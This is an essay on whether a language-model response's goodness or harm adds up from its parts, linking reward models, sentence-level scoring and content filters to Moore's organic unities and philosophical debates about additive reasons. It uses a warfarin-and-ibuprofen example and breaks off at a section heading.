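# Is the goodness or harmfulness of a response the sum of its parts?

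## What would it mean for a response to be the sum of its parts?

People who build and test language models can judge a response, meaning the complete text a model gives to one request, by reading it from start to end and giving it a single verdict. They can also score each sentence, factual claim or checklist item and combine the scores into one number. This second method assumes that the value of a response depends in some way on the value of its parts, and the simplest version of that assumption is that a response is worth exactly the sum of what its parts are worth. Philosophers have argued over claims like this for more than a century, in debates about what G. E. Moore called organic unities. A whole is an organic unity if adding up what its parts are worth separately gives the wrong total for the whole.

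### How a model writes, and how other models judge the result

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce the whole response. Each new token depends on the request and on everything already written, but not on anything that comes later. The procedure doesn't divide the response into claims or steps of an argument, so readers and graders do that afterwards.

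Predicting text well does not make a model a good assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) sets out the usual recipe. People see two or more outputs and pick the better one or rank them. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single number, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives the standard formula for training the reward model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to request x. For a pair in which people preferred response w to response l, training tries to make this quantity small:

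−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a reward model has no natural zero.

A content filter has the narrower job of blocking or flagging harmful text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of filters that label the user's request and the model's response each as safe, controversial or unsafe, and name a category of harm such as violence or self-harm. "Controversial" covers text whose harmfulness may depend on context, or which is classified differently under different applications' policies. One version of the filter reads the complete response, while another classifies it token by token as the model writes.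 OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026).

### What counts as a part, and what the score measures

The word "part" covers three things in this field. One is a segment of the text, such as a token, a sentence, or a reasoning step. Tokens are defined in advance, but someone has to decide what counts as a step, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes is hard. The size of the segment also affects what a score can measure. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that sentences carry the logic and overall quality of a response while tokens affect local precision, so scoring at only one size misses something. The word "not" matters a great deal in a safety instruction, but it would be worthless as a complete response.

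A factual claim is what a text asserts, whatever the wording. A sentence can make four claims or only part of one. In practice, the sentence is often used as the unit instead of the claim. For example, the training method in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses a body of reference text to give each sentence of a factual answer its own reward, then applies that reward to every token in the sentence.

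A criterion is a standard that a response meets or fails, such as "warns about dangerous drug combinations" or "stays under 200 words". A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. When a grader adds up the points on a rubric, the parts in the sum are properties of the response, not pieces of it. Staying under 200 words, for example, is a property of the whole response rather than of any one sentence.

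Graders also judge both helpfulness, which is how well a response serves the person who asked, and harmfulness, which is the damage it may do to that person or to others. A response can lack both, as when a model refuses to answer a cooking question. It can also have both. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* points out that a polite response free of profanity can still contain detailed instructions for a crime. Filters measure only harm, whereas a reward model typically combines helpfulness and harmfulness into one number. Helpfulness might be roughly additive even if harmfulness is not, so we should ask about each separately. A harm score need not be a sum either. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* uses the highest of the moderation service's category scores as the harmfulness of the whole response, so a text with mild problems in five categories counts as no worse than a text with one of them.

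### Two sentences about warfarin

An invented example makes the assumption precise. A user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a model what to take for a headache. The response can contain either or both of two sentences:

- A: "Ibuprofen works well for headaches."
- B: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin; together they can cause serious bleeding."

Britain's National Health Service, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, warns patients on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* explains that ibuprofen and similar painkillers can wear away the stomach lining and also make blood less likely to clot, through a different mechanism from warfarin's. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review, reports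 that in a Danish group of 51,794 patients taking oral anticoagulants, a class that includes warfarin, gastrointestinal bleeding was about twice as frequent when patients also took painkillers of ibuprofen's type.

We can give each of the four possible responses a value v to this user, counting help as positive and harm as negative, with an empty response worth zero. The numbers are invented for illustration, and only their pattern matters.

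| Response | Value v | Sum of the sentences' separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −6 | −6 |
| B alone | +5 | +5 |
| A and B | +6 | −1 |

Sentence A alone is true and dangerous, because it invites the user to take the wrong pill. B alone prevents that. The two together do slightly better than B alone, since A acknowledges the remedy the user probably had in mind and B explains why it is off the table. (A complete answer would go on to mention paracetamol, which the NHS considers safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain.)

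The tools for describing this pattern come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what players can gain by acting together. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents these tools for use in machine learning. The starting point is a value function, which assigns a number to every possible selection of players, with zero for the empty selection. Here the players are the parts of a response.

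The standalone value of a part, v, is what it would be worth if it were the entire response. Here, v(A) = −6 and v(B) = +5.

The marginal contribution of a part is the change in value when a writer adds it to parts already there. If S is any selection of other parts, the marginal contribution of part i to S is:

v(S and i) − v(S)

A contributes −6 on its own but v(A and B) − v(B) = 6 − 5 = +1 when added to B, so the same five words go from harmful to mildly useful. B's contribution also changes, from +5 on its own to 6 − (−6) = +12 when added to A, because there is then a specific mistake for it to prevent.

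The interaction between two parts is their value together minus the sum of their standalone values:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) = 6 − (−6) − 5 = +7

Interactions can also be negative. Suppose a response gives the warning in B twice, in different words. Each version alone is worth +5, but the pair is still worth about +5, so the interaction is about −5. Muschalik and colleagues call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only together. The term "redundancy" is slightly narrow for texts, since two sentences that contradict each other can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

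Strict additivity is the claim that a response is worth exactly the sum of the standalone values of its parts. For a response with n parts:

v(1 and 2 and … and n) = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)

The equation has to hold for every selection of the parts, as well as for the full set, to be of much use. A single response could satisfy it by luck, if one pair of sentences interacted at +3 and another at −3, and the equation could then fail once an editor cut a sentence. When it holds for every selection, each part makes the same marginal contribution whatever surrounds it. Conversely, if every part always adds its standalone value, building the response up one part at a time must end at the sum. One counterexample is therefore enough to refute strict additivity for a given request, and the warfarin response is one with the values above, since its parts sum to −1 but the whole is worth +6.

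Strict additivity allows the value of a sentence to depend on the request, but not on the other parts of the response. The −6 for sentence A depends on who is asking; for someone on no medication, "Ibuprofen works well for headaches" might be a good answer. Strict additivity allows this because v describes responses to one particular request, just as a reward model's score r(x, y) depends on the request x.

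The zero point needs some care when the values come from a reward model. Add ten to every value in the table, a change that preference training cannot detect, and the interaction formula gives 16 − 4 − 15 = −3 where it gave +7 before. The remedy is a longer formula, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states for two parts i and j added to any selection S:

v(S and i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

When S is empty and ten is added to every score, this comes to 16 − 4 − 15 + 10 = +7, the same as without the ten. Anyone testing a real scoring system for additivity has to either find out what score it gives an empty response or use only differences like these.

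We also have to decide what it means for a part to be absent. Muschalik and colleagues observe that applications of this mathematics typically need a notion of absence as well as a measure of overall worth. The natural way to remove a sentence is to delete it. Removing a claim may require someone to rewrite the sentence that contained it. A criterion is even harder to remove. To find the standalone value of "uses plain words", a grader would have to imagine a response that uses plain words and meets no other standard on the list, and it is not obvious what such a response would look like.

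### Why score by parts at all

The main reason to score the parts of a response, despite these complications, is that one number for the whole response teaches a model very little. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* calls such a score a relatively sparse signal, especially for long texts. A low score for a page of prose does not indicate whether the problem was a false date in the second sentence or a rude remark in the last. Scores for parts can show where the problem is and what kind it is.

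Nikulkov's experiments show how much a whole-response score can leave out. An ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the final token. When Nikulkov gave the largest such model in the study only the first half of each of two responses, it picked the eventual winner 60.1% of the time, not far above chance. Training the model so that its running score predicted its final score raised the figure to 88.9%. In one demonstration, a response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of an 8. The running score of a model trained the new way dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. This is a much richer signal, but Nikulkov notes that the running score forecasts how the finished response will turn out and does not measure the quality of the fragment itself.

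Parts are also easier to check. A person can compare sentence B with official drug advice in a minute, but judging whether a long medical answer is good overall takes expertise and patience, and two experts may weigh its strengths differently.

A filter that scores text as the model writes it can be cheap to run, but the labels it learns from can be expensive. Such a filter can step in before the user has read the harmful passage. *PGuard* (2026), a filter from Alibaba that reads the language model's internal signals at each token, added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running cost of a model with 122 billion parameters. However, *PGuard* reports that labels for individual tokens are expensive and that judging safety often means reading a span of text in context, so its labels cover longer segments instead.

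All of these advantages depend on having a way to combine the scores for the parts into a verdict on the response. Some systems add the scores. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes an earlier method that computes a response's reward by summing the rewards of all its tokens. This is strictly additive only if a token's reward doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Other systems also score the response as a whole. *Beyond Math and Code* adds separate whole-response rewards to its sentence rewards, with adjustable weights on each.

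The warfarin table illustrates how much can be lost by combining sentence scores badly. The response with both sentences has the highest true value, followed by B alone, silence, and A alone. Summing the standalone values drops the best response to third, below silence. If the model could offer B alone, a grader who used the sum would choose it and lose only one point. If the only options were the full response and silence, the grader would choose silence and leave the user without the warning, even though the score for each sentence was correct.

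## Can a whole be worth more or less than its parts?

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore described wholes like the warfarin answer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he warned against assuming that we can find out how good a whole is by adding up how good each part is. He was writing about intrinsic value, the value a thing has apart from anything it leads to. He accepted that a means to something else, such as a medicine, does good in one situation and harm in another. But he thought a thing's intrinsic value never varied with the situation, and he called it a paradox that the intrinsic values of the parts could still fail to add up to the value of the whole.

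### Moore's principle

The principle forbids assuming that a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values, but it doesn't specify how often that assumption is false. Moore thought it was certainly false for some combinations. He thought two good things can form a whole worth immensely more than the sum of their separate values. Adding something neither good nor bad to a good thing can produce a whole worth much more than the good thing alone, and two bad things can be much worse together than the sum of their separate badness. He was less sure that adding a bad thing to a good whole could ever improve it, though he thought it possible. In the warfarin table, adding sentence A to the warning does this. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) gives an example from painting that is easier to accept, in which an ugly patch of color makes the whole picture more beautiful.

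Moore's main illustration is the experience of seeing something beautiful. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness can't be worth much by itself either, because we are also aware when we look at something dull, and that experience may be worth nothing. Yet being aware of a beautiful object is very valuable. Neither part has that much value on its own, so the value must come from the combination.

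Moore judged what a thing is worth in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Commentators call this the isolation test. The standalone value of a sentence comes from a more modest version of this test.

Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. A valuable whole can have worthless parts, just as a pair of stones is two in number though neither stone is. Such a part resembles a means, because the valuable whole can't exist without it. But a means is necessary only because of the laws of nature, and under different laws we might have had the same good without it, whereas a whole without one of its parts is a different thing.

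Moore took the word "organic" from followers of Hegel and gave it a narrower meaning. They used it to say that a part, such as a living arm, has no meaning apart from its whole. Moore thought this contradicted itself, since we have to be able to think of the arm separately to say that it belongs to the body. An arm might have no intrinsic value alone even if its presence added great value to the body, but he argued that this added value does not belong to the arm. By the same reasoning, the marginal contribution of a sentence is a fact about the value of the response, not about any value the sentence itself has.

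### Pleasure in suffering, and punishment for crime

Moore's best-known examples come from *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book. One is cruelty, which he understood as enjoyment of other people's pain. He applied a version of the isolation test by imagining a universe whose only inhabitants had minds wholly occupied with cruelty, and always would. He judged that such a universe would be far worse than none at all.

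Moore gave two reasons to think that we dislike the enjoyment in this picture, and not only the victims' pain. If we hold the amount of pain fixed and increase the delight, the situation gets worse. And cruelty seemed to him just as odious when the pain is imaginary. Simple addition has trouble with the first judgment. Heathwood points out that if pleasure is good and suffering is bad, adding them up implies that when someone is already suffering, an onlooker's enjoyment of it makes the situation better.

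Punishment works in the opposite direction. A crime is bad and so is the pain of the person punished for it, but Moore thought the two together might be less bad than either alone. To explain how, *The Ideal* distinguishes a thing's value "as a whole" from its value "on the whole". The first is the value that comes only from combining the parts, and the second is that value plus the values of the parts themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crime is worth −5, the pain −5, and their combination +6, because justice has been done. The punished crime is then worth +6 as a whole and −4 on the whole, which is still bad but better than the −5 of an unpunished crime.

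Moore described the value "as a whole" as the difference between the value of the complete thing and the sum of the values of its parts. With two parts, this difference is the interaction, which was +7 in the warfarin example.

He was cautious about how much good could come of combining evils. He saw no reason to think that punished wickedness was ever good on the whole, even if it was less bad than unpunished wickedness. He thought pity for real suffering was admirable, and better as a whole than pity for imagined suffering, but that the real suffering always outweighed it, so nobody should want people to suffer so that others can pity them. He thought the total could be positive only where the evil is imaginary, as in the appreciation of tragedy.

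### Two accounts of where the extra value goes

One can accept Moore's claim that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts without accepting his claim that the parts keep their values. In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguishes two interpretations of the principle. On the holistic interpretation, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their values and the whole has a further value that is added to theirs. On the conditionality interpretation, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts can change in value when they enter a whole, so no further value needs to be added. According to Heathwood, Kant's view of happiness was of the second kind, because Kant held that happiness is good only when a person with a good will has it.

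Hurka finds that the two interpretations can always reach the same total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains why. Let two parts be worth a and b on their own, and let c be the value of the whole as a whole. For Moore, the total is a + b + c. Someone who thinks that the parts' values change within the whole can say that the first part is now worth a + c and the second is still worth b, which gives the same total. This works for any value of c, positive or negative.

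This disagreement matters even though it never affects the total. Moore believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of its surroundings. A pleasure that feels the same in a kind person and a cruel one must then have the same value in both, so he had to attribute any difference in value to the whole. Anyone who thinks a thing's relations to other things can affect its value can attribute the difference to either the pleasure or the whole.

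The accounts also suggest different feelings about the parts. If deserved punishment turns the criminal's pain from bad to good, plain joy would seem to be the fitting response to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, this is wrong, and a better response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain. Moore's account makes sense of this mixture, since the pain stays bad. It does less well with cruelty. If the torturer's pleasure is still good in itself, we ought to be a little glad of it even while we condemn the whole scene, and few of us are. Hurka concludes that each interpretation is sometimes better at expressing a given view about value.

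Anyone who holds that the parts change in value also has to say which part changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* asks why, when one person enjoys another's pain, we should say that the pleasure has become bad rather than that the pain has become worse. Moore doesn't face this question, because he attaches the badness to the combination.

### Dancy's argument and Brown's reply

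Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, appeals to a link between values and reasons to defend the view that a part's value can change when it joins a whole. If something is valuable, we have reason to protect it or bring it about. Some parts are worthless on their own but necessary to a very good whole. Moore accepted that it is much more desirable for such a part to exist inside that whole than elsewhere. So we have more reason to bring it about there, yet on his account it has no more value there. To preserve the link between reasons and values, we have to let the part's value rise when it joins the whole.

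A defender of Moore can answer that the reason comes from the value of the whole. Whether this is good enough depends on whether a reason to produce something must always rest on the value of that very thing. (Dancy also thinks that reasons themselves vary with context, so that a fact which favors an act in one case may count against it in another.)

In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), a reply to Dancy, Campbell Brown sets out two conditions. Invariabilism holds that a thing has the same value in every context. Additivism holds that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Together they imply atomism, or strict additivity, on which the value of every whole is the sum of the fixed values of its parts. Brown considers atomism absurd, so at least one of the two conditions must be rejected; Moore rejects additivism, and Dancy rejects invariabilism.

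Brown sides with Moore for two reasons. First, he argues that Dancy's view needs more values than we can use, since it gives each thing one value considered by itself and others considered as a part of different wholes. Brown thinks we need only the values of things considered by themselves, because wholes are among those things. Second, he argues that fixed values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons, which Dancy also accepts and claims as support for his own view.

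Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore’s Value Invariabilism vs Dancy’s Variabilism*, disputes the argument about unnecessary values. In his example, a person we can call Ann takes pleasure in the belief that Ben admires her. Her pleasure is worth +5. Ben may in fact admire her (+5), be indifferent to her (0) or loathe her (−5). Fletcher uses these numbers to show how Moore would treat the three cases:

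| Ben's real attitude | Sum of the two parts | Value of the whole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admires Ann | +10 | +20 | +10 |
| Is indifferent | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| Loathes Ann | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Dancy can say that Ann's pleasure is good in the first case and bad in the last. Moore has to say that it is worth +5 throughout and that we were evaluating three different wholes. Fletcher argues that neither view is simpler, because Moore's needs a new object for each new value that Dancy's needs. He adds that Moore's view can misrepresent what we think. When we learn that a punished man was innocent, we seem to change our minds about that punishment rather than switch to evaluating something else.

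Whether Moore's and Dancy's views are tied on complexity, as Fletcher says, depends on how we count. With two parts, Moore's view requires three numbers: one for each part and one for the whole. Dancy's requires four if both parts can change inside the whole, and the counts are equal only if we decide beforehand which part will change. Fletcher's example does this by letting only the pleasure vary. Brown's complaint therefore has some force wherever we can't say which part has changed. But it concerns only simplicity, and a simpler theory can still be wrong about the punished man.

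Fletcher also notes that Dancy distinguishes the value a part has inside a whole from the value it contributes to that whole, and allows a part to contribute less value than it has. So Dancy rejects additivism as well, although Brown's argument doesn't depend on this.

### Can we save the sum by choosing better parts?

Some philosophers doubt that the examples show that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A life that gets steadily better may seem preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if the days in each add up to the same value, and a varied life may seem preferable to a monotonous one. Heathwood reports the reply that improvement and variety have good effects, such as preventing boredom, and that these effects may be enough to explain our preferences.

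This reply doesn't help much with cruelty, where Moore had set effects aside. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, discusses that example under the name Schadenfreude. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain. Zimmerman assumes that this is bad and, for illustration, values it at −10. It seems to contain a smaller fact, that John is pleased, which we might value at +5. If nothing else in it has any value, the combination must be worth −15 as a whole to bring the total to −10. Mary's pain can't easily account for the missing badness, because John may only think she is in pain.

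Zimmerman answers that the fact that John is pleased has no value, not even a value of zero. He calls it "evaluatively inadequate" because it leaves out too much for us to call it good, bad or neutral. If it were good, it would be fitting to welcome it for its own sake, but when we think about John enjoying Mary's pain, we find nothing to welcome. Without the +5, the example has no good part that turns bad in the whole, so it is no longer evidence against addition.

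An innocent pleasure might well be good, and Zimmerman need not deny this. But "John is pleased" is less specific, since it is true whether John's pleasure is innocent or malicious. John's malicious pleasure includes the fact that he is pleased, but it does not include an innocent pleasure.

Adding up values can also count the same thing twice. If John is sitting down while he enjoys Mary's pain, then "John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting" is presumably also worth −10, and if he is smoking a cigar we can describe a third fact worth −10. If we added these up, each irrelevant detail would make the scene worse. Zimmerman therefore adds only basic values. A fact has basic value if it has value and none of its smaller parts does. John's pleasure at Mary's pain has basic value, but the versions that mention sitting or the cigar do not. Zimmerman wants to defend the claim that a whole is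 worth the sum of the basic values in it.

The philosopher Noah Lemos, who defends Moore's principle, has objected to several steps of this argument. He and Zimmerman agree that the isolation test needs repair, since John's being pleased can't exist without John. They think we should instead consider a fact while ignoring its surroundings. Lemos says that Zimmerman then breaks this rule, because he withholds judgment on John's pleasure by considering the good and bad settings in which it could occur. Zimmerman replies that he mentions the settings only to make clear which fact he means.

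Lemos's other objection is harder to answer. It seems right to prefer the bare fact that John is pleased to the bare fact that Jane is in pain, which is difficult to explain if neither fact has any value. Zimmerman says that each fact can hold only because some more detailed fact does, and that we prefer the first for the sake of those details. This works on a simple theory in which every pleasure is good and every pain is bad, since John's pleasure is then better than Jane's pain whatever the details are. It is less convincing if some pleasures are bad, because the details might then make John's pleasure worse than Jane's pain.

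Zimmerman admits that compassion is a harder case for him. When Jane is pained by Mary's suffering, many people think her response is good, yet her pain still seems bad. He once treated this pain as too unspecific to have value, but now thinks that was a mistake. He suggests instead that the whole contains another part, Jane's feeling an appropriate emotion, whose value may balance the pain. He doesn't argue that it does, but says he knows of no good reason to deny it. But this extra part looks very much like Moore's "value as a whole" with a new name. W. D. Ross had already objected to this kind of move in 1930, writing that when elements are valuable because of how they relate to one another, we can't fairly count their being together as one more element.

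The appeal to basic values faces a related worry. Zimmerman allows that, on an extreme view, only the entire world might have basic value. There would then be only one value to add, so the sum would be correct whatever the world was like. If we choose parts large enough to contain all the interactions, additivity is no longer very informative. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, similarly argues that additivity is significant only where, roughly, both the parts and the wholes can exist independently.

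Zimmerman concludes that Moore was too quick to call the existence of organic unities certain, but he does not claim to have shown that there are none. He also doubts that the question matters much, since both sides usually agree about how good or bad the wholes are.

### Adding values without a scale

Moore defined an organic unity by comparing the value of a whole with the sum of the values of its parts, which assumes that values can be added. Lemos also raises this problem. If Mary's pain is only imagined, it may have no precise length or intensity, and John's pleasure in it may have no precise value either. Zimmerman suggests using ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a value between −12 and −8 and another between +2 and +4 have a sum between −10 and −4. Lemos doubts that we could choose the right ranges, and Zimmerman isn't sure whether that difficulty is one of principle or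 only of practice.

A more basic problem is that even precise values often don't add up the way lengths do. If one rod is longer than another, it still gives the longer total after we attach the same third rod to each. But suppose a concert makes a slightly better evening out than a play. For someone who already has a concert ticket for the next night, the play may be the better addition. If values simply added up, the first comparison would require the concert's value to be higher than the play's, and the second would require it to be lower.

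No set of numbers can then both match our comparisons and add up. This is awkward for Moore's definition, which compares the whole with a sum that may not be meaningful. A safer definition would avoid addition and use only the reversal, where one thing is better than another alone but worse as part of a whole. To apply it, we only need to be able to say which of two options is better.

The warfarin answer passes this stricter test. Including "Ibuprofen works well for headaches" makes the response worse if the warning is absent and slightly better if it is present. So the conclusion that the values of the two sentences don't add up holds even if the invented numbers are quite wrong, as long as they rank the four responses correctly.

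### Does the bad sentence stay bad?

We can now describe the complete warfarin answer in either of Hurka's ways, and the second way comes in more than one version:

| Account | Sentence A in the answer | Sentence B in the answer | Added by the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences keep their values | −6 | +5 | +7 | +6 |
| A changes | +1 | +5 | 0 | +6 |
| B changes | −6 | +12 | 0 | +6 |

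On the first account, the recommendation of ibuprofen is as bad as it would be without the warning, but the answer is good because the warning and the combination outweigh it. On the second, the recommendation is no longer bad. On the third, the recommendation is still bad, but the warning has become more valuable. We could also divide the +7 between the two sentences in any proportion, and we couldn't tell from the total which division was right.

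Moore's reason for preferring the first account doesn't apply here. He held that parts keep their intrinsic value, but sentence A is bad as a means, because of what it may lead someone to do, and he agreed that a means can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. It makes more sense to ask whether the harm remains. A criminal's punishment hurts just as much when it is deserved, so it seems right to keep counting the pain as bad. If the user reads both sentences and doesn't take the ibuprofen, sentence A has caused no bleeding for the warning to outweigh, and it is more natural to say that the sentence is no longer bad. For any users who read only the first line, the danger is as great as before, so sentence A is still bad.

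## Do moral reasons add up?

Anyone writing the warfarin answer has to decide whether to include the sentence about ibuprofen. Philosophers usually discuss decisions in terms of reasons, the facts that count for or against an act. One reason to mention ibuprofen is that the user probably has it in mind, and a reason not to is that some users will stop reading after the first line. Even if organic unities prevent us from adding up the values of the sentences, we might still hope to decide what to write by adding up the reasons on each side.

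### The additive model

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes a man called Andy choosing between two apartments. He lists the pros and cons of each, decides how much each item matters, and looks for the apartment with the better balance. Berker points out that Andy can do this without using numbers or literally adding anything.

The additive model takes the image of weighing literally. In the version that Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, sets out, we first list the factors that bear on the decision. Write x = 1 for a factor that is present and x = −1 for one that is absent. Each factor also has a weight w, which is positive if its presence favors the act and negative if its presence counts against it. With n factors, one ought to act if:

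w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

Keeling uses "ought" in a weak sense, to mean "is permitted to". In his dentist example, a toothache is a reason to go and a fee is a reason not to. Suppose the toothache has a weight of 3 and the fee a weight of −1. For someone who has a toothache and must pay, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so they ought to go. For someone with no toothache and a free appointment, both signs flip and the total is −3 + 1 = −2, so they ought not to go.

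The fee has the same weight whether or not the tooth hurts. If weights never change, we can learn a factor's weight from one well-chosen pair of cases and use it in every other case.

### Two drownings and the additive fallacy

The best-known argument of this kind is in Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). The American Medical Association had said in 1973 that doctors could sometimes stop treating a dying patient but could never kill one. Rachels suspected that this policy rested on the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. To test the belief, he described two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

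Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith killed and Jones let die, he concluded that this difference doesn't matter in itself. He then argued that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. He thought killing seems worse because most of the killings we hear about are murders, while the people we hear of letting someone die are mostly doctors with kind motives.

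Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called arguments like this contrast arguments and questioned the additive model they assume. If that model is correct, Rachels's reasoning works. The motive, the victim and the outcome contribute the same amount to both drownings, so subtracting one total from the other leaves only the difference between killing and letting die. If that difference is zero for the drownings, it is also zero in the hospital.

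But suppose that killing is worse than letting die by 10 × (1 − m), where m runs from 0 for a purely merciful motive to 1 for a purely selfish one. The difference is then zero for Smith and Jones, whose m is 1, and 10 for the doctors, whose m is 0. Rachels would be right about the drownings but wrong about medicine, because killing would be worse than letting die except when the motive is purely selfish. This formula may be wrong about ethics, but it is consistent with both drowning cases, so they can't rule it out.

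Multiplication causes a different problem. Suppose an act's badness is the harm it does multiplied by a number for the method. If the drownings are equally bad, the numbers for killing and letting die must be the same, and Rachels's conclusion holds in every case. But if killing doubles the badness, it adds 5 to a harm of 5 and 50 to a harm of 50, so a single pair of cases can't show how much killing adds in general. If something else makes the total zero, as self-defense might, doubling it makes no difference.

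According to *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (Robinson, 2011), Kagan suggested that we could allow for such interactions by giving up either additivity or atomism. Additivity is the assumption that adding up the contributions settles the status of an act. Atomism is the assumption that no factor can change the weight of another or turn it from a reason for an act into a reason against. (Brown used "atomism" for strict additivity; here it means something closer to what he called invariabilism.) The multiplying example gives up additivity rather than atomism, since killing has the number 2 in every case. The example with the motive is most naturally read as giving up atomism.

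Contrast arguments can also contradict one another. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill notes that Rachels's pair of cases makes killing seem no worse than letting die, while Hill's own pair makes it seem worse. Hill concludes that at least one of these intuitions must be mistaken. This follows if the distinction between killing and letting die has the same weight in every case, but if its weight varies, our judgment of each pair may be correct.

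### Dancy's holism

Jonathan Dancy, who argued against Moore that parts can change in value, also rejects atomism about reasons. He thinks one consideration can affect the weight of another. On his view, known as holism about reasons, a fact that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, which allows the funniness to count without being a further reason. If the remark is also offensive, its offensiveness may be a disabler, which stops the humor from counting at all. A mood that is too somber can be an intensifier, because it makes a joke especially welcome. An attenuator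 weakens a reason without removing it, as when half the audience has heard the joke before.

Dancy's view depends on a difference between disabled and outweighed reasons. An outweighed reason still has weight and would be decisive if the opposing reasons were weaker, while a disabled reason has no weight at all. For example, a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but a promise made under threat may be no reason at all.

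It can be hard to tell a disabler from an attenuator. In *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, Schroeder (2008) discusses a case in which you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and hurry away. You have good reason to believe that he stole it. Many philosophers judge that if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, what you saw is no longer a reason to believe this. Schroeder then adds a third identical brother, Tam. Concluding that Tom is the thief would now be an even worse mistake. This suggests that Tim had only weakened your reason, since otherwise Tam would have had nothing left to weaken.

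### Holism and moral principles

Dancy and other particularists use holism to argue that morality doesn't depend on principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that they reject two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, lying, for example, is always wrong. Under a weaker, "pro tanto" principle, lying always counts against an act, even if saving a life can outweigh it. Particularists think that both kinds have exceptions. In the board game Diplomacy, deceiving other players is part of the game, so the fact that a statement is a lie may not count against it at all.

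But holism alone doesn't rule out principles. "That a remark is funny is a reason to make it, if the audience is receptive and nobody will be offended" is a principle, even though it allows the importance of humor to vary. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make this reply and suggest that Kant held a similar view. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. To get from holism to particularism, one would also have to show that the conditions never end or follow no pattern.

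Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If to be good is simply to be a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

Schroeder thinks reasons seem to defy generalization because claims about them are themselves general. When we call something a reason, we usually mean that it is a fairly weighty one, which requires that nothing else in the situation weakens it too much. We can't be sure of this from a partial description, just as we can't be sure that all swans are white however many white ones we have seen. But that doesn't show that reasons follow no rules.

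Berker argues that particularists may be left without a clear idea of what a reason is. They say that a reason counts in favor of an act, but they also hold that no finite rule determines which facts are reasons or how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker thinks this makes it hard to explain what "counting in favor" means.

### Can we keep the weights fixed?

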